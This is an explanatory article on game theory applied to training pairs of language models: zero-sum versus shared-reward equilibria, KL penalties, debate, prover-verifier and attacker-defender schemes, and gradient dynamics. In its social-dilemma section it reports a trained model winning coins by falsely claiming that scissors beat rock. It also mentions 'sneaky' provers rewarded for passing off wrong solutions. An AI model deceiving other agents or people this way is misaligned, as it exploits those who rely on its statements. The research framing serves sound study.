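# Nash equilibria in zero-sum and identical-interest games as models of language-model training

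## What are the two kinds of game, and what does a Nash equilibrium say in each?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's outcome depends on the choices of others. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved its first major theorem, for two players with exactly opposed interests. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, extended the idea of a solution to any finite number of players with any pattern of interests. His solution, the Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

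Most reinforcement learning trains one model against a fixed source of reward. Some schemes instead train two models at once, and each model's reward depends on the outputs of both. The models may compete for a judge's preference or work on a joint task for a joint reward. The best policy for either model then depends on the other model, which keeps changing. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) that finding the best strategy against another decision-maker is generally not a well-defined optimisation problem. An equilibrium, rather than an optimum, therefore describes where such training could settle. How informative an equilibrium is depends on the game. The difference is clearest between games with opposed rewards and games with one shared reward, which Ozdaglar and colleagues place at two extremes of the spectrum.

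### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

A two-player game consists of a set of actions for each player and a rule that assigns each player a reward for every pair of actions. For a language model, an action is a completion, the whole text that the model produces in answer to a prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible completion, and the software around it draws one at random using those probabilities. The model's policy is the set of these probabilities for every prompt. Game theorists call a policy that randomises a "mixed strategy" and one that always picks the same action a "pure strategy".

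A player's payoff is its expected reward, given both policies. Below, x stands for the first player's policy, y for the second player's, and u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) for the two payoffs. A best response to y is a policy that earns the first player the most possible against y. A pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other:

u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) for every x′, and u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) for every y′.

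In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Two players may therefore be in equilibrium even if both could do better by changing strategies together.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may randomise. Nash proved this by mapping each combination of policies to the set of combinations that respond best to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. Nash's result applies to language models if their completions have a maximum length, even though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and completions of 1,000 tokens give 10 to the power 5,000 possible actions.

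Nash (1951) showed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that an equilibrium policy gives positive probability only to actions that do best against the other player's policy, because a player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. So if a player randomises between two actions at equilibrium, both must give it the same expected payoff. This makes equilibria easier to find by hand.

No trained model will meet these conditions exactly. Ozdaglar and colleagues define an approximate equilibrium by allowing some slack: no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing alone. A closely related quantity is the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

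gap(x, y) = [max over x′ of u₁(x′, y) − u₁(x, y)] + [max over y′ of u₂(x, y′) − u₂(x, y)].

Neither bracket can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. A gap of ε implies that neither player can gain more than ε. Conversely, if neither player can gain more than ε, the gap is at most 2ε.

Language-model training usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to limit how far the policy moves from a fixed reference model (often the model as it stood before this stage of training). The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current policy and the reference model. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a completion's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over completions from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the current policy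 concentrates on text that the reference model rarely produces. For example, if there are only two possible completions and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, a policy that always produces the first has a penalty of about 0.69β.

An equilibrium of the penalised game need not be an equilibrium of the original game. But at an equilibrium of the penalised game, switching to another policy can raise a player's original reward by at most β times that policy's divergence from the reference model. Otherwise the gain would exceed the penalty, and the player would do better to switch. So when β is small, an equilibrium of the penalised game is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, provided that the best responses are not too far from the reference model.

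### Opposed rewards

In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff is the negative of the other's. A game whose payoffs add up to any other constant can be treated the same way. For example, if a judge must prefer one of two answers and each model's payoff is its probability of winning, the payoffs add up to 1, and subtracting one half from each gives a zero-sum game with the same best responses. If each model also has its own KL penalty subtracted from its payoff, the sum is no longer constant, but adding each model's penalty to the other's payoff makes the game zero-sum again. This leaves every best response unchanged, because neither model can influence the other's penalty.

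The standard small example is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First player: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When q is above one half, the first player does best by always showing heads. The second player's best response to that is always tails, the first player's best response is then also always tails, and the best responses continue in a cycle. The game's only equilibrium is p = q = ½, where both players are indifferent between heads and tails and each has a payoff of 0.

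Suppose the first player had to announce its policy before the second player chose. If it announced a pure policy, the second player could always respond with a win. *Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005) shows that with pure policies only, the first player can secure no more than −1, and the second player can hold the first to no less than 1. Randomising closes this gap, because either player can secure 0 by announcing that it will play each of its two actions with probability one half.

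Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. With u for the first player's payoff,

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is the payoff the first player can guarantee when it commits first, and the right side is the payoff it gets when its opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, and this shared payoff is called the value of the game. A player who commits to a mixed policy reveals the probabilities of its actions but not which action it will draw, and at the optimum, revealing those probabilities does not lower its payoff.

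The value of a zero-sum game need not be 0. *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) gives the example of an election in which one candidate campaigns on the economy or society and the other on morality or tax cuts. Against morality, the first candidate gains 3 million votes with the economy and loses 2 million with society. Against tax cuts, the first candidate loses 1 million with the economy and gains 1 million with society. Suppose the first candidate must announce the probability of choosing each issue. An even split guarantees nothing, because the opponent can respond with tax cuts. Choosing the economy with probability 3/7 guarantees an expected gain of 1/7 of a million votes against either response. If the opponent must announce first, the best choice is morality with probability 2/7, which limits the first candidate to the same 1/7. Each candidate chose these probabilities separately,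 assuming the other would respond as well as possible, and the two choices are best responses to each other. Daskalakis proves the general theorem by writing each player's problem as a linear program (the maximisation or minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints). The two programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. The proof also gives an efficient way to compute an equilibrium, at least when one can write down the payoff table.

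A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but the choice among them hardly matters. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) both be equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y. The second holds because y′ is the second player's best response to x′, and so makes the first player's payoff as small as possible. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse chain, u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y). All four payoffs are therefore equal, and every equilibrium gives the first player the same payoff, the value v.

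The crossed pair (x′, y) is also an equilibrium. It gives the first player v. The first player cannot earn more than v against y, and the second player cannot push it below v against x′, so neither gains by changing policy. Daskalakis calls this corollary "Anything Goes", because any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other. In training, two teams could therefore solve the same zero-sum game separately, arrive at different equilibria, and pair one team's first player with the other team's second player, and the new pair would still be in equilibrium. Daskalakis also shows that each player's equilibrium policies form a convex set, so the average of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy.

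The definition also guarantees each player a minimum payoff. If (x, y) is an equilibrium, y is the opponent's best response to x, so the first player gets at least the equilibrium payoff v against any opposing policy w, or u(x, w) ≥ v. This holds even against opponents that played no part in finding the equilibrium. The minimum can be low. In matching pennies, playing heads and tails with equal probability earns 0 on average even against an opponent that always shows heads, while a player who noticed the habit could earn 1 every round.

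The floor survives approximation. In a zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel out of the Nash gap, which becomes

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

Optimisation theorists call this difference the duality gap. The first term is at least v, since by the minimax theorem no opposing policy can hold the first player below v. The second term is what x secures against its worst opponent, which is at most v. If the gap is ε, x must therefore secure at least v − ε, and by the same reasoning y concedes at most v + ε. The two shortfalls add up to exactly the gap. In matching pennies, the gap equals |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. If the first player shows heads 60 per cent of the time and its opponent does so half the time, the gap is 0.2, and the first player's lowest expected payoff against any opponent is −0.2. The gap for a single pair of policies thus bounds how far any opponent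 can push either player below the value it could guarantee itself. Computing the gap requires true best responses, because an opponent that fails to find the best attack makes the gap look smaller than it is.

### Shared rewards

In an identical-interest game, both players receive the same payoff, u₁ = u₂ = u. In the following coordination game, each player receives 10 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently.

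| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| First player: B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium, since a player that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 10 to 0. Both playing B is an equilibrium for the same reason, with a fall from 2 to 0. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. A player is indifferent between A and B when its partner chooses A with a probability p such that 10p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 1/6. If both players do this, each player's expected payoff is 5/3.

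In an identical-interest game, the team optimum, the pair of policies with the highest common payoff, is always an equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing its policy alone, the common payoff would rise, so the pair would not have been the optimum. But an equilibrium may be far from the team optimum, because each player's policy only has to be the best response to the other's. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems*, a 2025 paper on team decisions, notes that control theorists call equilibrium in a team problem "person-by-person optimality".

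An equilibrium is guaranteed to be a team optimum only if the payoff has further structure. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) proves this guarantee for players with identical costs under an added assumption. It is enough for the common payoff to be smooth and jointly concave in both policies, because then improving one player at a time cannot get stuck below the maximum. The coordination game doesn't meet this condition. Midway between the A-A and B-B equilibria, both players choose A half the time and the payoff is 3, but concavity would require at least 6, the average of the equilibrium payoffs 10 and 2. The payoff dips between the two equilibria, and neither player can move from one to the other alone.

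Players from different equilibria can also do badly together. A first player from the A-A equilibrium and a second player from the B-B equilibrium earn nothing. This can happen even when the equilibria are equally good. Nash's 1951 paper includes a game that pays both players 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. Both matching equilibria are team optima, yet a player from one and a player from the other get −10 each. Nash called the game "unsolvable", a term he used for games whose equilibria are not interchangeable. Similarly, two teams of models may each have reached the team optimum in training, and a new pair with one member from each team may still do as badly as the game allows.

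The protective property also disappears. Choosing A is one player's part of the team optimum, but it earns 0 if the partner chooses B. In the 10/2 game, the policy with the best guarantee plays A with probability 1/6, which earns 5/3 on average whatever the partner does. This is the policy from the worst of the three equilibria. A player that prepares for the least helpful partner therefore gives up most of what a good team could earn.

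The Nash gap does not distinguish good equilibria from bad ones. Here are six pairs of policies from the 10/2 game, with the common payoff and Nash gap of each.

| Policies | Payoff to each player | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both always A | 10 | 0 |
| Both A with probability 0.9 | 8.12 | 1.76 |
| Both A with probability 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both always B | 2 | 0 |
| Both A with probability 1/6 | 1.67 | 0 |
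| One always A, the other always B | 0 | 12 |

Two players that choose A nine times in ten earn four times as much as two players that always choose B, but their Nash gap is larger, so choosing the policies with the smaller gap would select the lower-earning pair. The shortfall at a gap of zero also has no upper limit. If the payoff of 10 were 1,000, B-B would still be an equilibrium worth 2. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) show in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* that the same is true of teams that act over many steps, where suboptimal equilibria can perform arbitrarily worse than an optimal one. They conclude that guaranteeing convergence to some equilibrium is not satisfactory when the designer wants the team to perform well.

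In a zero-sum game, forbidding the first player one of its actions can never lead to an equilibrium that is better for that player, which Rubinstein asks his students to prove. In the coordination game, forbidding the first player to choose B leaves A-A as the only equilibrium, so a pair that would have settled at 2 now gets 10. A designer can therefore improve a team's result by restricting what a model may do, if the restriction removes the worse equilibrium.

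### Potential games

Potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, behave much like games with a shared reward even when the players' rewards differ. A game is a potential game if there is one function Φ of both policies such that, whenever one player alone changes its policy, its payoff changes by the same amount as Φ. Every identical-interest game is a potential game, with the common payoff as Φ. A game in which each model receives a shared reward minus its own KL penalty is also a potential game, with the shared reward minus both penalties as Φ.

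Matching pennies is not a potential game. If both coins start on heads and the losing player switches each time, each switch raises that player's payoff by 2, and after four switches both coins are back on heads. A potential function Φ would have to rise by 8 over those four switches and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

A maximum of Φ is an equilibrium, by the same argument as for the team optimum. It need not be good for anyone, because Φ measures only what a player gains by changing strategy alone, not how the change affects the other player. In Daskalakis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two suspects who both stay silent get half a year in prison each, and two who betray each other get five years each. A suspect who betrays a silent partner goes free, and the partner gets ten years. Betrayal therefore saves a suspect half a year if the other is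 silent and five years if the other betrays. If we set Φ to 0 at mutual silence, it is 0.5 when one suspect betrays and 5.5 when both do. The potential is highest at mutual betrayal, where each suspect serves ten times as long as under mutual silence. Theorems about reaching the maximum of a potential are therefore theorems about the players' common good only when the potential is the reward that the designer cares about.

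If training brings two models with opposed rewards to a small Nash gap, the gap alone limits how badly either model can do against any opponent in the game, whichever equilibrium the training approached. Models with a shared reward can reach a gap of zero and still fall short of the team optimum by any amount, and the result depends on which equilibrium the training reaches.

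## Which kind of game does a given training setup define?

The rewards a designer gives two models determine which kind of game they play. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) classifies games between two speakers by the total reward each collects over a conversation. Any game that is neither zero-sum nor identical-interest is mixed, meaning the players can cooperate to increase their combined reward while still competing over how it is divided. Few training schemes are strictly zero-sum or identical-interest, if only because each model usually has its own KL penalty. But many have the same best responses, and therefore the same equilibria, as a game that is strictly one or the other.

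### The shared part and the opposed part

Let A be the first player's payoff and B the second player's. Then

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2 and B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that every two-player game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of an identical-interest game and a zero-sum game. If the players' payoffs are A and B, both players receive (A + B)/2 in the identical-interest game. In the zero-sum game, the first player gains (A − B)/2 and the second loses the same amount. The split is unique because adding A = S + D and B = S − D gives S = (A + B)/2, which also determines D.

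In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| First vendor, second vendor | Profits | Shared part | Opposed part (first vendor's gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
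| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

The first vendor earns more at the beach whatever the second does. If the second vendor moves there from the airport, it loses $140 in the shared part and gains $160 in the opposed part, for a net gain of $20. Both therefore end up at the beach and earn $400 in total, when they could have earned $680. With binding agreements and side payments, the vendors could collect the $680 and divide it 440 to 240. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) develops this solution into a general theory. Ordinary training offers no such agreements, so the equilibrium is the more relevant prediction.

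A designer can directly adjust the shared and opposed parts of the rewards. If X and Y are the models' individual scores, and training rewards the first model with X + λY and the second with Y + λX, the shared part is (1 + λ)(X + Y)/2 and the opposed part is (1 − λ)(X − Y)/2. Setting λ = 1 removes the opposed part, and setting λ = −1 removes the shared part. Liao, Tomlin and Klein used rewards of this form to train language models on the negotiation game Deal or No Deal.

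The players' behaviour can change well before λ reaches 1. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators score 3 each, two defectors score 1 each, and a lone defector scores 5 while its partner scores 0. At λ = 0, defecting raises the opposed part of a player's payoff by 2.5 and lowers the shared part by 0.5 against a cooperator or 1.5 against a defector. Scaling the opposed part by 1 − λ and the shared part by 1 + λ gives a net gain from defecting of 2 − 3λ against a cooperator and 1 − 4λ against a defector. Below λ = 1/4, both players defect. Between 1/4 and 2/3, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, so each pure equilibrium has one cooperator and one defector. Above 2/3, both cooperate, although until λ reaches 1 their rewards still differ whenever their scores do.

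### Changes that leave best responses alone

The size of the shared part can be misleading, because some terms in a payoff have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a designer adds a term h(y) to the first player's payoff, where h depends only on the second player's policy y. The first player receives h(y) whichever policy it chooses, so the term cancels out of every comparison between its policies. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls such terms "nonstrategic", and *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) calls two games that differ only in such terms "strategically equivalent". Strategically equivalent games have the same best responses, the same equilibria and the same Nash gap for every pair of policies.

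This gives a simple test for each class:

- A game is equivalent to a zero-sum game exactly when the sum of the payoffs has the form f(x) + g(y). Subtracting g(y) from the first player's payoff and f(x) from the second's makes the sum zero, and neither subtraction affects a best response.
- A game is a potential game exactly when the difference between the payoffs has the form f(x) + g(y), because the same kind of subtraction then makes the two payoffs equal.

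Multiplying one player's whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change its best responses either, but it can make an opposed game look mixed. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) contains a three-by-three example whose shared part looks substantial but is a sum of row terms and column terms plus one quarter of the opposed part, Z. Apart from the row and column terms, the players therefore receive 5Z/4 and −3Z/4, which is a zero-sum game with the two payoffs scaled differently.

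Equivalent games can give their players very different payoffs. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma above receives a bonus of 3 whenever the other defects. Defecting is still the best response whatever the other player does, but two defectors now get 4 each, while two cooperators still get 3 each. Candogan and colleagues show that a suitable choice of nonstrategic terms can make a game's equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Equivalence therefore concerns only how the players will act, and a designer has to assess separately whether the outcome is good.

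### KL penalties when both models answer a given prompt

Suppose that the prompts come from a fixed set and that neither model sees the other's answer before writing its own. Let K₁(x) and K₂(y) be the models' divergences from their reference models, averaged over the prompts. If the rewards are opposed, the payoffs are

u₁ = u(x, y) − β₁K₁(x) and u₂ = −u(x, y) − β₂K₂(y).

Only the penalties remain in the sum, so it has the required form. In the equivalent zero-sum game, the first player receives

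ũ₁ = u(x, y) − β₁K₁(x) + β₂K₂(y)

and the second receives −ũ₁. If instead both models receive u before penalties, only the penalties remain in the difference between the payoffs, so the game is a potential game.

Economists call the opposed case a contest, in which each competitor's payoff is its chance of winning a prize minus the cost of its own effort. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use the same rearrangement to show that contests are equivalent to zero-sum games. They also prove that the equilibrium is unique if each player's payoff in the zero-sum version is strictly convex in the other player's strategy. KL penalties meet this condition because ũ₁ is linear in y apart from the strictly convex term β₂K₂(y). A preference game therefore has exactly one equilibrium if both models have a positive penalty and the reference models give every completion some probability. Uniqueness is not guaranteed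 with shared rewards, because a small penalty leaves both the good and bad equilibria of a coordination game in place.

The minimum payoff doesn't carry over from the zero-sum version as directly as the equilibrium does. In the zero-sum version, the first player's equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value v against any y. The player's actual payoff leaves out the term β₂K₂(y), so the policy guarantees only v − β₂K₂(y). An opponent can therefore push the first player below v by moving far from its reference model, although it incurs a large penalty for doing so.

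### KL penalties when one model writes the prompt

The argument can break down if one model writes the prompt that the other answers. Let x(s) be the probability that an attacker writes prompt s, and let k_s(y) be the defender's divergence from its reference model on that prompt. Training code normally computes the penalty on the prompts that come up, so the defender's penalty is

β₂ Σ_s x(s) k_s(y).

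This penalty depends on both policies. If the defender changes its answer to one prompt, it incurs a penalty for the change only when the attacker sends that prompt. No sum f(x) + g(y), where x and y are the two policies, can reproduce this pattern, so the game is not, in general, equivalent to a zero-sum game. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a preference game with the same feature. A "follower" reads the "leader's" answer before writing its own, and its penalty is an average over the leader's answers.

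An attacker rewarded only for success may choose a different attack from one in a zero-sum game. Suppose a defender already answers two prompts as well as it can, given its penalty. The attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time on prompt P, where the defender's penalty is 0.2, and 40 per cent of the time on prompt Q, where the penalty is 0. An attacker rewarded only for success chooses Q. In a zero-sum version, the defender's penalty is added to the attacker's reward, so the attacker chooses P for a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

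A designer could restore the zero-sum structure by actually adding the defender's penalty to the attacker's reward, but this would reward the attacker for any prompt that draws the defender away from its reference model, even towards a safer answer. The designer could instead compute the defender's penalty on a fixed set of prompts. The penalty would then depend on y alone and the equivalence would hold again, but nothing would keep the defender near its reference model on other prompts.

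Shared rewards run into the same difficulty. If one teammate writes a plan and another carries it out, the second teammate's penalty depends on the plans it receives. The difference between their payoffs then no longer separates into one term for each teammate, and the game may not be a potential game. The fix is simpler here, because subtracting both penalties from each teammate's payoff makes the payoffs identical again. In a conversation of several turns, each model responds to text the other has written, so each model's penalty depends on the other's behavior.

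### Where common training schemes fall

The table applies these tests to six kinds of training. In debate, two models argue before a judge. In prover-verifier training, a verifier learns to check solutions that a prover writes. Some versions include a "sneaky" prover that is rewarded for convincing the verifier that wrong solutions are correct.

| Setup | What each player earns | Who moves first | Rewards as implemented |
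|---|---|---|---|
| Preference game | Each model: its probability of winning the comparison, minus its own KL penalty | Neither | Opposed, after the rearrangement above |
| Attacker-defender training | Attacker: a reward for unsafe replies; defender: a reward for safe ones, often with a bonus for helpfulness | Attacker | Opposed if one safety score sets both rewards; otherwise usually mixed |
| Debate | Each debater: a reward if the judge sides with it | Depends on the format | Opposed between the debaters |
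| Prover-verifier training | Verifier: a reward for accuracy; prover: a reward for convincing it of correct or, if sneaky, incorrect solutions | Prover | Mixed: close to shared with a helpful prover, close to opposed with a sneaky one |
| Assistance game | Human and assistant: the human's reward | Usually the human, who demonstrates or instructs | Shared, but only the human knows the reward |
| Team with one outcome reward | Every member: the same score | Neither, or members in sequence | Shared; mixed if members act in sequence and pay separate KL penalties |

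The name of a scheme does not settle its class. Among attacker-defender schemes, for example, Self-RedTeam is a zero-sum design and AdvGame is not.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced assistance games. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at the start what the human values and has to infer it from what the human does. The human's actions therefore both earn reward and inform the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as if alone can fall short of the team optimum, because the robot may learn more from a less rewarding action. How much the robot learns from an action depends on how it interprets that action, so a human and a robot that follow different conventions can do badly together even though they receive the same reward.

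In practice, developers usually train an assistant on an estimate of what people want. If the human's payoff is X and the assistant's reward is an estimate X̂, the zero-sum part of the game is (X − X̂)/2, half the error in the estimate. The players' interests are therefore identical only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

### What is lost between the two classes

A mixed game can lack both the guaranteed minimum payoff and the interchangeable equilibria of a zero-sum game. Unlike the team optimum of an identical-interest game, the outcome with the highest total payoff need not be an equilibrium, as the vendor example showed. A mixed game may also have no potential function, and then players who keep improving their own payoffs can cycle through the same strategies.

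Candogan and colleagues split every game into a potential part, a nonstrategic part and a "harmonic" part, which accounts for the game's cycles. Matching pennies is a harmonic game. Harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium in pure policies, but they always have one in which every player chooses among its actions with equal probability. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this split to measure how close a game is to a potential game, on a scale where a harmonic game scores zero.

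Games close to one of the two classes keep some of its properties. Candogan and colleagues show that if the payoffs in two games never differ by more than ε, every equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, in which no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating alone. Suppose that the scores X and Y lie between 0 and 1 and that λ = 0.9. The opposed part is then at most 0.05 in size, so no model can gain more than 0.1 by deviating alone from the team optimum of the shared part. At λ = 0, the same calculation gives a bound of 1, which rules out very little.

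### Language models in social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tests what reinforcement learning does to language models in mixed games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, each to maximise its own reward over ten rounds. They used a multi-agent version of GRPO, which compares the reward from each run with the average reward from similar runs.

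One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, repeated every round. The researchers labelled the actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls that could be worth 1 or 10 to each player. Both players saw all the values and stated at the same time how many items they wanted. If they asked for too many, the game divided the items in proportion to their requests. In Trust-and-Split, the players divided ten coins. Each player had a hidden rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchanged messages before making their claims.

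All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Split No-Comm they claimed as much as possible of every item, including items that the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Two such players divide the coins equally and average 27.5 each per round, but they would average 50 each if every coin went to the player with the winning hand.

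Training on the sum of both players' rewards (λ = 1) nearly solved this problem. Models trained this way averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split when they played each other. But they had not learned to defend themselves against a greedy partner, and when they played models trained only on their own reward, they averaged 17.5 while their opponents averaged 50.6.

Larger models that had not trained on the game were also easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger one. In some games the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

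Greedy play is not the only equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the players care enough about later rounds and don't know which round is the last, two players who follow tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's previous move) are also in equilibrium. They score 3 per round, while two players who always defect score 1. The researchers' remedy, Advantage Alignment, is meant to steer training towards reciprocal play of this kind. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better than average it turned out for the learner. Advantage Alignment adds the other player's advantage with a changing weight:

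A₁(t) + λ(t)A₂(t), where λ(t) = cγ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k).

Here c sets the strength of the effect, and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. The expression resembles the reward X + λY, except that λ depends on how the game has gone. Training reinforces actions that help the other player if earlier rounds went well for the learner (λ > 0), and actions that hurt that player if they went badly (λ < 0). The researchers also had the learner play against earlier versions of itself.

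Qwen models trained this way averaged 41.6 against each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy models they averaged 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0, losing by much less than the models trained on summed rewards had. In Split No-Comm they averaged 109.8 against each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. A new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, however, the Advantage Alignment models took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, averaging 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1, so the method does not make models purely cooperative.

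The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the other player's rewards, which a developer would not normally have if another company ran the opposing model. The evidence that the trained models resist exploitation is limited to the opponents they faced. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee like the one an equilibrium provides in a zero-sum game.

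## What does it mean for training to converge to an equilibrium?

The guarantees of an equilibrium apply to a trained model only if training reached the equilibrium, and papers use "converge" for several different results. Let (x_t, y_t), called an iterate, be the two players' policies at step t of a run of T steps.

| Claim | What it means as training goes on |
|---|---|
| Last-iterate convergence | The Nash gap of the current pair goes to zero |
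| Random-iterate convergence | The average of the gaps of all pairs so far goes to zero |
| Best-iterate convergence | The smallest gap so far goes to zero |
| Average-iterate convergence | The gap of the averaged policies goes to zero |
| Vanishing regret | Each player's regret, divided by T, goes to zero |
| Vanishing gradients | The slope of each player's payoff in its own parameters goes to zero |
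| Flat reward | The players' rewards stop changing |

### The smallest example

Suppose the first player chooses a number x, the second chooses y, both between −1 and 1, and the first player's payoff is xy. This is matching pennies in different coordinates. If p and q are the players' probabilities of heads, setting x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 turns the payoff (2p − 1)(2q − 1) into xy. The equilibrium of matching pennies, where both players choose heads half the time, becomes (0, 0). This is still an equilibrium if both players receive xy, since each player is indifferent when the other chooses 0.

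Gradient training moves each player a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff. With a step size of 0.1, the first player moves from x to x + 0.1y. If the rewards are opposed, the second player moves at the same time from y to y − 0.1x. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Each step therefore rotates the pair around the equilibrium by about 5.7 degrees and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by the square root of 1.01. After 100 steps, that distance is about 1.64 times what it was at the start. A run that starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0 ends near x = −0.70 and y = 0.42. The Nash gap, which is |x| + |y| in this game, rises from 0.5 to 1.13 and never falls below 0.5 during the run.

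If the players share the reward xy, the second player moves to y + 0.1x instead. Each step multiplies x + y by 1.1 and x − y by 0.9, so the players grow more alike and move away from (0, 0). From the same start they reach x = y = 1 in 16 steps, if each stops at the edge of the permitted range. Both then always show heads and earn the maximum of 1. The players converge to (0, 0) only if they start exactly on the line x = −y. That point is a saddle, from which the payoff rises in some directions and falls in others. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) argues against Nash equilibrium as a target for gradient methods, using the shared game without limits on x and y. The saddle is the only equilibrium of that game, so an algorithm that always found an equilibrium would end there.

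### Cross-derivatives

The two games behave differently because of how each player's gradient depends on the other player's parameters. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) collects these dependencies in a matrix M, where each entry is the derivative of one parameter's gradient (the row) with respect to a parameter (the column). The off-diagonal entries are the cross-derivatives. With opposed rewards, the gradients are y and −x, so M has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With a shared reward, the gradients are y and x, so the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

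Every square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The shared game's matrix is symmetric, and the opposed game's is antisymmetric. A gradient step multiplies the position (x, y) by I + 0.1M, where I is the identity matrix. When M is symmetric, the step stretches or shrinks the position along fixed directions, here by a factor of 1.1 along x = y and 0.9 along x = −y. When M is antisymmetric, its eigenvalues are imaginary, here i and −i, and the step rotates the position. The step's eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.1i, which have absolute value √1.01, so each step also multiplies the distance from the origin by √1.01.

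A game whose antisymmetric part is zero everywhere is a potential game, and gradient steps climb its potential. Letcher and colleagues call a game whose symmetric part is zero everywhere "Hamiltonian", after the equations of classical mechanics. In a Hamiltonian game, infinitely small gradient steps keep the length of the gradient constant, so the path in the xy game would be a circle. The path spirals outward because the steps have finite size.

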